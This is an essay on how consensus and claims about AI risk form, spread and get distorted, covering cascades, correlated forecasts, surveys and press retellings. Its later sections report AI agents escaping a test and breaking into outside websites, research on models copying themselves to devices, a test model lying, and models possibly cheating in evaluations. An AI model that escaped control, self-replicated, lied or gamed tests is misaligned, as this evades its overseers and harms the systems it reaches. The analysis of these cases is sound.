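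The order in which people speak also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the person with the best evidence decides first, everyone else copies her immediately, even if her evidence is only slightly better. A group might do better if its least reliable members spoke first, but it is hard to see how that would happen. When Geoffrey Hinton or Stuart Russell gives an early opinion on AI risk, a less famous researcher who agrees afterwards may add very little evidence.

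### What breaks a cascade

These cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. A single piece of public evidence, even one slightly weaker than each person's private evidence, can make people start using their own judgement again. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations, with private evidence that is right 75% of the time, people end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. If public evidence is released an average of once per thousand people, this rises to 86%, and with ten releases per thousand it rises to 98%.

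Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. Six participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter was drawing balls from. Each heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one draw, which pointed to the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed, but people copied less than the theory predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that participants whose draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

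Goeree and colleagues then ran longer versions with 20 or 40 people in each line. A cascade started in all 322 lines, but only 25 cascades lasted unbroken to the end. The person who broke a cascade had contrary evidence 84% of the time, so a break gave the people behind them real information. When one cascade replaced another, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse. A group therefore benefits when people give a little extra weight to their own evidence. In the two-in-three example, if people with balanced information always trusted their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, wrong cascades would fall from 29% to 20%.

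Cascades of this kind explain yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign an open letter, better than they explain timelines or probabilities. Someone who says 12% after hearing 10% reveals a little of her own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. AI researchers also publish their reasons. If everyone could see everyone else's evidence, it would accumulate and eventually overturn a wrong consensus. In practice, this works only for readers who can assess the reasons.

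A run of similar statements isn't always a cascade. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), his thread prompted "a slew of others" at leading AI companies to speak out. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had worked on the problem for years and probably didn't get his opinion from Coxon. Coxon wrote that many senior researchers soften what they say to the press. His thread probably made it easier for worried people to speak. If so, each new statement was evidence of one more person's opinion. But people who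 thought he was wrong had less reason to say so that week, and a reader counting statements would have missed them.

The same caution applies to video interviews with twelve current and former employees of three AI companies, which the non-profit Palisade Research published soon afterwards. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of the companies, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members were over-represented.

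### A hundred opinions worth five

People who don't copy one another can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same books or trained under the same teachers. Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the value of their agreement. Suppose *n* people estimate the same number, their errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two people's errors is *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

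*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 people and *r* = 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about five.

| Correlation between errors | 10 opinions are worth | 100 opinions are worth | 1,000 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, its effective number of independent opinions approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between people's errors. At a correlation of 0.2, even a million people provide no more evidence than five independent people would. One person whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's soon becomes more useful than another hundred who think alike.

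The correlation *r* is between people's errors, not their opinions. Everyone agrees that Paris is the capital of France because it is, so the formula gives no reason to discount their agreement. Researchers can measure *r* only on questions that have since been answered, which rules out the probability of catastrophe. Shorter-term forecasts offer some clues. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, compared a group's forecasts for 2025 with what happened. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), but too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. If the errors had been independent, high and low guesses would have largely cancelled out, so the misses on revenue and public concern suggest shared assumptions.

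The forecasters had a lot in common. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Any agreement among these forecasters about catastrophe is partly because people with that outlook took part.

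*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme case. It asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes earlier human estimates of the risk. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, all 241 answers would be worth about two independent opinions, and even those two might partly repeat what people had already said.

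### Whose timelines are they?

Many people in AI safety can say when they expect human-level AI, but Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few had worked it out for themselves. *Deference* means holding a view because someone else holds it, without having assessed the reasons. Clarke feared that everyone was treating everyone else's timelines as independent when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. Hearing the same date repeatedly would then make people too confident in it. He suggested that people say whom they defer to and ask others how they arrived at their numbers.

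If his suspicion were right and a thousand people copied ten independent thinkers in equal numbers, the average correlation between their errors would be about 0.1, and by the formula their opinions would be worth exactly ten independent ones. If half copied one thinker and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine, their opinions would be worth only 3.6.

Double counting can mislead a single reader too. Suppose you start at even odds on a claim, and three people each tell you that their evidence favours it by 2 to 1. If they looked at separate evidence, the odds multiply to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all their evidence came from the same person, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

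Clarke then asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. Ninety-one people answered in October 2022. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each received at least twice as many mentions as anyone else. The next most common were Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027. Clarke and his co-author grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought all three held views that depended on similar assumptions.

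These results partly support his suspicion, since five people stood out and three of them thought alike. But many respondents said they relied on their own judgement. Anyone who saw the post could take part, and people with views of their own may have been keener to do so. Respondents may also have overstated their independence. One later admitted that they had perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view, when much of it came from spending time with a group and picking up its beliefs. We also can't tell from 91 volunteers on two forums in 2022 how AI researchers or officials form their opinions now.

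A commenter on Clarke's post argued that even people who weigh technical reasons may be deferring without noticing. Someone who hears a clever argument for short timelines hears it because another person chose to repeat it, and may never learn which counterarguments that person left out. Another commenter recalled asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach some milestone soon. They said that smart people they trusted had told them, and the commenter traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their answers therefore amounted to one opinion, though it proved right when the milestone arrived about a year later.

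Some newer surveys ask questions that make the answers harder to treat as independent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the expert panel it launched in 2025 to predict what share of panellists would say that AI progress by 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer, 23%, is an estimate of what colleagues will think. The institute stopped presenting it as a plain probability of the scenario after criticism recorded in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

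### People who stop reading

Defenders of an unusual belief often say that almost everyone who has engaged with the arguments for it agrees. The economist Philip Trammell explained how this could happen even if the belief were false. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it unconvincing lose interest and leave. The others raise objections, hear the replies and either leave or continue. After a few rounds, most who remain are believers, because only people who found the earlier arguments plausible heard the later ones.

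Suppose a case for AI catastrophe has five steps, and each listener has an 80% chance of accepting each one and leaves at the first step they reject. Of 1,000 people who start, 410 reach the fifth step and 328 accept it. That is about a third of the original group, but 80% of those who heard the whole case. The believers also find every sceptic unreasonable, because whichever step a sceptic rejected, 80% of the people who heard it accepted it.

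Believers are likely to think they have answered every objection, because they hear few objections to the later steps of an argument once the people most likely to raise them have left. Abrasive or very long writing has the same effect because it drives critics away early. This might be one reason critics refuted many weak arguments about AI risk but left the more substantial ones largely alone.

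Agreement in an audience can come from who chose to attend. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was between 40% and 60% before the speakers began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The event's organizers worded the question slightly differently and asked it more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people go to talks about AI risk.

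Sceptics go through the same process. A sceptic might argue that language models only imitate text, that they have no goals, that engineers can switch them off, that companies exaggerate for profit, and that regulation would therefore do more harm than good. People who find the second step weak stop reading sceptical writers, and some gradually move towards the other side. If 80% accept each step, sceptics will also find that most people who heard their whole case agree with it. A computer scientist who gave up on Bostrom after a chapter may know a dozen colleagues who were also unimpressed, but who all stopped reading at about the same point.

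People on each side can also treat an opponent's claim as evidence that the opposite is true. A commenter on Clarke's post suggested that when a critic such as Gary Marcus says current methods can't lead to human-level AI, some people in AI safety become more confident that human-level AI is coming soon. This response assumes that Marcus is reliably wrong, which requires as much evidence as assuming that someone is reliably right.

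One reply to Trammell is that the process he describes happens in every field. Few people who reject the first lecture on evolution go on to a doctorate in biology, yet biologists are right about evolution. Another is that although selection makes agreement among those who finish weak evidence, the share of starters who finish convinced may still be informative. If a sound argument keeps 90% of its audience at each of five steps and an unsound one keeps 80%, then 59% of those who start will accept the first and 33% the second. Unfortunately, people who leave early are hard to count.

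Many people also hear the whole case and still disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about whether AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace. Despite their expertise, they remained divided on whether this is possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be. The best test of whether hearing the whole case leads people to agree would randomly assign some of them to hear every argument on both sides. Field's reading experiment used random assignment but lasted only minutes, so it tested the first step at most.

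### What a survey of researchers adds

Surveys partly remedy both problems because they can reach people who never chose to join the debate. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, and people often misquote a statistic from its 2022 survey. Its latest results came out in September 2026, but researchers had answered in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

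Respondents gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 18% that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median had been 5% and the mean 16%.

The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and across all versions of the question 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%, perhaps to 5%. The mean, which rose by about two percentage points, is a better measure of the change.

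The low response rate matters more. The question was answered by 1,489 people, and the 51% who gave a probability of at least 10% make up about 4% of everyone invited. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share giving 10% or more would be 34%. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it can't show whether worried people replied more often than unworried people in the same group.

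Wording has a large effect on researchers' answers. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for any occupation. Although the two sound nearly equivalent, Portfolio reports that researchers saw a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. That 56-year gap is much larger than the change in the answer to the first question over the previous two years, when the date moved 17 years earlier. People with firm, well-reasoned timelines would not vary this much. The question about catastrophe also covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human power, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

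The survey's main contribution is to show that concern extends well beyond the AI safety community, since its respondents are more independent of that community than the people in Palisade's videos or on LessWrong. But the respondents aren't independent of one another. Their timelines changed most between 2022 and 2023, when their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047. ChatGPT appeared in that period, followed by Hinton's warning and a great deal of press coverage. Some respondents may have revised their estimates because they used the new systems, and others because famous colleagues had become worried. To separate the two, a survey would have to ask respondents where their estimates came from.

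AI researchers are also an unusual sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since pessimists are less likely to enter the field. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it recruited. Those employees know the newest systems best, but they also have the most money at stake.

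More recent polls are much smaller. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift any of these figures by nearly ten percentage points.

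### In defence of deference

A minister who tried to check every claim about AI, vaccines and bridges personally would make worse decisions than one who asked good experts. Even in the cascade example, people who copied others were right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for those who judged alone. A hundred opinions that are worth only five independent ones are also still better evidence than a single opinion. If five people judge independently and each has a two-in-three chance of being right, the majority will be right 79% of the time.

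Choosing whom to defer to takes less expertise than answering the question, because readers can compare a source's past predictions with what happened. The forecasters who predicted AI benchmark results well in 2025 have earned some trust about benchmarks in 2026, but much less about extinction, which is a different kind of question and one where nobody has a track record.

Deference helps the person who defers but can hurt everyone else, as when the second diner followed the first to restaurant A. Users of Clarke's forum partly solve this by keeping two numbers. An *independent impression* is the estimate a person would give without counting other people's opinions, and an *all-things-considered view* takes those opinions into account. A researcher whose own reasoning gives a 3% chance of catastrophe, but who knows that the median among her peers is 10%, might sensibly plan for 7%. If she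 tells her colleagues 7%, they will count their own opinions a second time when they listen to hers, so she should tell them 3% and explain why. One of Clarke's commenters warned that the two numbers are hard to keep separate and start to influence each other over time.

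## What happens to a claim as it is retold?

People who retell a claim in their own words nearly always shorten it, and they have to choose what to leave out. If a researcher tells a colleague that she sees a 3% chance of catastrophe, he may remember it as "a few per cent", and a journalist who hears that may write that she "fears" a catastrophe.

Qualifications are easy to lose even when everyone means well. Suppose Ben's test result has three: the model lied in only 3 of 20 runs, the instructions tempted it to lie, and nobody has repeated the test. Ben tells Dev, who tells Hana, who tells Emil, who tells Goran. If Dev, Hana and Emil each have an 80% chance of passing on each qualification they hear, independently of the others, Goran has a 13% chance of hearing all three (0.8⁹) and a 12% chance of hearing none.

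### Chains of retelling in the laboratory

Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier studied retelling directly in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015). They arranged people in chains of ten. The first person read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent used in soaps and toothpastes, and then talked about it with the second, who talked to the third, and so on.

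The accounts became shorter and less accurate with each conversation. Chains that started from the same material ended up with different stories. People passed on their sense of triclosan's danger more faithfully than they passed on the facts. They selected and altered details to suit what they already thought, and the next person's judgement shifted in the same direction. When Moussaïd and his colleagues simulated this process on a computer, slight leanings grew into strong ones, even if the starting message contradicted them. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* adds that selecting and altering details in this way can push groups with different starting views further apart.

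That mechanism doesn't favour alarm over reassurance, so a group inclined to think triclosan harmless would drift towards thinking it very safe. In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills tested whether retelling shifts information in a particular direction by having people pass written messages along chains of eight. Some chains began with balanced information about nuclear power, which many people dread because its accidents seem catastrophic and beyond their control, and others with balanced information about food additives, which people dread much less.

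Messages contained more negative statements the further they passed along a chain of people, and the effect was largest for nuclear power. People who received more negative messages came to see more risk and wrote more negative messages themselves, though those who knew more about the subject were less affected. In some chains, Jagiello and Hills also showed the original balanced text to people further down, but this did not reduce the bias toward negative statements.

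By this reasoning, claims about human extinction should become more frightening as people retell them, and claims about biased hiring software should change less. But neither experiment tested claims about AI, and both made distortion harder to catch than it is in real life, because each person heard from only one other. Someone who reads three independent accounts can notice where they disagree. Still, re-exposure to the original failed, so a link to the source may not repair a bad summary. Most readers don't click the link, and the experiment suggests that some of those who do will keep repeating the summary.

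### Amplification and its baseline

Jagiello and Hills were testing part of an older idea. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and seven co-authors proposed the *social amplification of risk* to explain why the public worries a great deal about some hazards that experts consider minor, and little about others that experts consider serious. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a common example of the first kind. It released little radiation but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

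*Media amplification under the floodlight* divides the process into two stages. The first begins with a *signal event*, such as the appearance of a new hazard, which people take as a sign of something larger. *Amplification stations* then select, interpret and pass on information about it. News organizations are the obvious stations, but individuals and groups can be stations too, according to *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19*. In the second stage, people's reactions lead to further effects, such as lawsuits, higher insurance costs and loss of trust in institutions. These can do far more damage than the original event.

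The stations can also weaken the signal, and a hazard that nobody talks about may do more harm because nobody prepares for it. Because the idea fits both panic and indifference, it is useful for describing reactions but weak at predicting them. *The social amplification of risk framework* accordingly calls it a conceptual framework rather than a theory.

No one can say that the public has amplified a risk without knowing how large it is, and experts disagree greatly about the chance of catastrophe from AI. Researchers can still compare a retold claim with the original, which requires no opinion about the risk. A retelling that departs from its source is distorted even if it is closer to the truth.

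Media coverage affects how risky people think AI is. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* reports a 2026 experiment with about 490 participants on whether people accept generative AI for health advice. Participants who read coverage stressing the risks perceived more risk than those who read coverage stressing the benefits, whatever else they learned about the system. The coverage accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk not explained by the other factors, compared with 5% for whether the system was a specialist medical model and 7% for whether it did better than expected. Both groups read slanted coverage, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from alarming one group and how much from reassuring the other.

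### The certainty trough

People who retell a claim may also be surer of it than the person who made it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who estimated the missiles' accuracy knew how many assumptions had gone into their figures. People who supported the missile programmes but did not do this work had fewer doubts. Opponents, and people committed to rival weapons, doubted the figures most. MacKenzie called this pattern the *certainty trough* because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle.

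In the invented network, Ben has reason to be cautious about his result because he remembers the runs he discarded and the instructions he rewrote. Emil trusts Ben's laboratory but has never seen the transcripts, so he lacks that reason for caution. A colleague in the ministry who thinks the whole subject is hype would doubt the result more than Ben does.

MacKenzie's curve was a sketch, and the edges of the trough may lie elsewhere in other fields. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people close to the work do not always doubt it, because some modellers had become too attached to their models to see the faults. The same could happen to someone who has spent years building a test for deception. A survey could easily check for the trough in AI by asking researchers, the staff of organizations that cite them and their critics how confident they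 are in the same ten results. Without such a survey, it is reasonable to suspect that the trough applies to AI risk claims, but the wording of particular claims is only indirect evidence for it.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They stated on one slide that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct from our inability to control AI. In a *New York Times* essay that month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The slide and the comparison spread widely.

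The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which invited about 4,270 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 replies (17%). AI Impacts asked one group of respondents for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so half of those who answered this question gave 10% or more.

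Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traced the statistic in April 2023 in *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?* She found that only 162 people had answered the question, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81. The slide also omitted the words about disempowerment. Harari, Harris and Raskin kept those words in their essay, but their comparison with the aeroplane covered only death. The comparison also presented people who had written conference papers as the builders of the machine, though many had no part in building the most advanced systems.

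AI Impacts had asked another group a broader version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and the median answer was 5%. A catastrophe from losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI, so it can't be more probable than the whole category, yet the median for the narrower question was 10%. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people had answered the two questions, or to the way a specific story can seem more likely than a general one. A writer could quote either figure accurately, depending on whether they wanted a striking number or a calming one.

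The small number of answers matters less than it may seem, because AI Impacts chose at random who received which question, and with 162 answers the margin of error on "half" is about eight percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from the 83% of invited researchers who did not reply. On another question in the same survey, which many more people answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In 2023, AI Impacts found that between 38% and 51% of a larger sample gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

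Mitchell's criticism of the wording therefore still applies, but the number has held up fairly well among people who answer such surveys. It would be accurate to say that about half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

### Code "all over the internet"

The second case has no original document to check. In a CNBC interview on 16 September 2026, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang said he had met the head of an AI laboratory the day before. As quoted by the entertainment news site Comic Sands, Yang said this person "has this belief" that the bots that had escaped in July had planted self-replicating code "all over the internet", which new bots would find and start copying themselves. In this account, the internet was therefore unusable for testing models, and companies would have to build artificial internets.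 Yang added that this was why they wanted a slowdown.

The first version of the claim was already second-hand, and Yang went from reporting a belief to stating it as fact within the same interview. International Business Times' *Andrew Yang Claims Rogue AI Agents Spread Self-Replicating Code Across the Internet* (2026) opened by saying that the unnamed laboratory head had "warned" him that agents may already have spread such code. The line under its headline attributed to "some leading AI labs" the milder worry that data could become unreliable if agents were allowed to spread code. This changed the source from one person to several companies, and the claim from something that had supposedly happened to something that might.

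Two other articles, Cadena 3's *Conversaciones sobre la seguridad de la IA se vuelven virales* from Argentina and Habertürk's *Yapay zeka güvenliği tartışmaları kontrolsüz büyüyor* from Turkey, wrongly said the interview was on CNN. Both paired it with the same podcast by an OpenAI researcher and made many of the same points, so they probably drew on a single article and are not independent sources.

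Some of what Yang described did happen. During a security test at OpenAI in July, agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Comic Sands, they used public websites to exchange information and commands. A week before the interview, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the intrusions went beyond Hugging Face. However, the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that their *weights*, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers.

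Gadget Review, a technology site quoted by Comic Sands, checked the rest and found none of it in the public record. For agents, leaving messages for one another during an attack is not the same as filling forums with code that will make future models multiply. No document supports the supposed motive for a slowdown, which was Yang's interpretation or his source's. Cadena 3 cites an AI security professional who thought the scenario unlikely and noted that researchers could filter out such code if they found it. The laboratory head may have known something unpublished, exaggerated the messages between agents, or been misunderstood by Yang, but nobody could ask because Yang did not name the person.

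Some critics went too far in the other direction. Townhall, a conservative news site, called the story "wildly untrue" and stated that models lack the freedom to gain access to outside systems and run themselves there. But the agents in July had gained access to outside systems, obtained credentials and run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They had not moved their weights there, so Townhall had better grounds for saying that models can't run themselves on outside systems, but it wrote as though access were impossible too. It also described a test in which someone posted on X telling any AI that read the post to replicate. Nothing happened, but that would be expected even if Yang was right, since a single post may never have reached an agent able to act on it.

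Self-replication was no longer purely speculative by then. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described successes in controlled tests and included experts who thought it too soon to panic. On the available evidence, Yang's claim is unsupported and improbable, but it can't be ruled out.

The AI-made videos of runaway robots that circulated in September 2026 had even less support. Yang's listeners could compare the retellings with his interview, but a fabricated video has no earlier version to check it against, so a viewer has to ask whether anyone can name the place, the robot's owner or a witness. People can also describe the video to friends who never see it and so can't notice the visual flaws that might have given it away.

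### Smart ovens and headlines

Retellings of Anthropic's research on household devices can be checked against a written original. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves between cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would reach that level by the end of the year, and small self-copying systems "may be possible soon after".

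The research post's own title is less careful than its first sentence. Readers can easily take the title as a statement about what AI models may already be able to do, and many readers of a research post see only the title.

Press coverage mostly kept the subject of the research but lost some of its caution. ABC News' headline, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), stayed fairly close to the source. Cybernews chose a much livelier headline, *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, but noted in its summary that broad autonomous spread was not imminent. Digital Trends used the word "imminent" in its headline, *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The Straits Times ran a Reuters report under a sober headline, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, but the text changed two details.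 Among the critics, Townhall published a second article that dismissed the research as exaggerated.

| Subject | What Zhou and Freeman wrote | How others retold it |
|---|---|---|
| When small models might do it | "May be months away" | "Imminent" (Digital Trends) |
| What small models can do now | Many of the individual steps | "The many steps needed" (The Straits Times) |
| What may happen by the end of 2026, if progress continues | Small models match the larger ones' results in simplified tests | Small models can replicate autonomously (The Straits Times) |
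| How fast the copies would double | In days | In roughly a day (Digital Trends) |
| Which models are meant | Small models in general | Some of Anthropic's own smaller models (Townhall) |

In the second row, "many of the steps" became "the many steps", a small change in wording that turned a partial ability into a complete one. The Straits Times corrected that impression in its next sentence by reporting that small models struggled to finish the sequence. According to a summary at the top of the page, labelled as AI-generated, they could complete "parts of the process", which is closer to the original than the journalist's wording.

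Townhall's mistake about whose models these were matters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explained that the concern was about models that anyone can download and run. If the models had been Anthropic's own, the company could have kept them private, and the warning would have made little sense.

Critics of the research often attacked the strongest version of its claims in circulation. Nolan quoted Gregory Kurtzer, the head of a software company, who rejected the idea that AI models "can" replicate in this way and complained that the researchers had made the test too easy. Townhall quoted Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, who answered "Not yet" to whether the research was evidence of AI programs spreading by themselves in the real world. Zhou and Freeman had called their tests simplified and said that small models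 still failed at the complete task, and they had not claimed to show real-world spread.

The real disagreements were narrower. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* concluded that the models able to do the whole task were too large for the devices, while those small enough couldn't do it reliably. Anthropic expected that gap to close soon. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, said he would have guessed mid-2027, but that Anthropic might know more than he did. Michael Bailey, who studies malicious software at Georgia Tech, also expected such systems to appear. He objected to the term "self-replicating" because the researchers had not shown a program making full copies of itself, and he thought ordinary security measures would still be the right defence. A reader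 who saw only "imminent" and "exaggerated" could not have judged whether Canal's date was better than Anthropic's or whether Bailey was right about the name.

### Reassurances change too

Jagiello and Hills found that messages became more negative as people rewrote them, but people who can choose between ready-made messages may prefer to send good news. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants in online networks could send "safe" or "danger" signals as a possible disaster approached. They sent safe signals more often, and those signals spread faster than danger signals even when they were false. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* repeated the game over several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread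 further in later rounds. Participants had apparently learned from experience, which people can't do with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

Reassuring claims about AI lose their qualifications the same way warnings do. *RepliBench*, an earlier set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, found that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many components of it and were improving rapidly. Someone who repeated only the first half would make the finding sound more reassuring than it was.

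Townhall's article on the household devices correctly reported that Anthropic's tests were run under very favourable conditions. It also described a model that ran, very slowly, on a group of cheap television boxes, but concluded a few paragraphs later that nobody had yet shown that an AI model could run on a smart appliance. The article ended by claiming that AI was "firmly within human control" and had shown little sign of being anything else. Three months earlier, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted, OpenAI's agents had entered another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. Humans later regained control, so Townhall could defend its claim about the present, but its claim about the past was wrong.

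## Who checks claims about AI risk, and how fast?

An accurate retelling repeats any errors in its source. If Zhou and Freeman had misread their own tests of small models, even the most careful newspapers would have passed on the mistake. Only someone who understood the original work and could see enough of it to find the fault would have caught it.

### The checks in use

| Check | What it examines | Who takes part | Usual time | What it tends to miss |
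|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference peer review | Method, novelty, whether the results support the conclusions | A few specialists chosen by the organizers | Three months or more | Errors in data and code, which reviewers seldom rerun |
| Open comment on preprints | Whatever a reader notices | Anyone | Hours to years | Papers that no skilled critic happens to read |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Arguments, assumptions, sometimes calculations | Forum members | Hours to days | Objections from people who avoid the forums |
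| Company publication review | Mostly legal and reputational risk | Employees | Varies | Bias in what the company allows out |
| Independent evaluation | A model's behaviour, or an incident | A few organizations with access | A week to several months | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Fact-checking | Quotations, statistics, events | Journalists and volunteers | Hours to weeks | Forecasts and arguments |
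| Structured disagreement | Why two camps differ | Invited participants | Months | Facts that neither camp can establish yet |

Reviewers at AI conferences often disagree about the same paper. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed mainly on which papers to reject, so acceptance is only modest evidence that a result is right.

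LessWrong readers can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, and votes from established members count for more. But readers can see the current score before they vote, which encourages them to follow earlier votes.

Review inside a company can stop research before it starts, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check. The former employee who described OpenAI's process to Transformer said it influenced which projects people took on, because they didn't want to spend time on a paper that the company might not clear.

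Independent evaluators work more slowly than forum users because they have to run the models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model typically takes at least one or two weeks. Staff launch about 1,000 runs, restart those that break, and have several people review any in which the model may have cheated. METR does not measure every new model.

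Fact-checkers can check statistics more easily than forecasts. Melanie Mitchell traced the "half of AI researchers" statistic to its source within weeks, but nobody can yet check the forecasts behind it.

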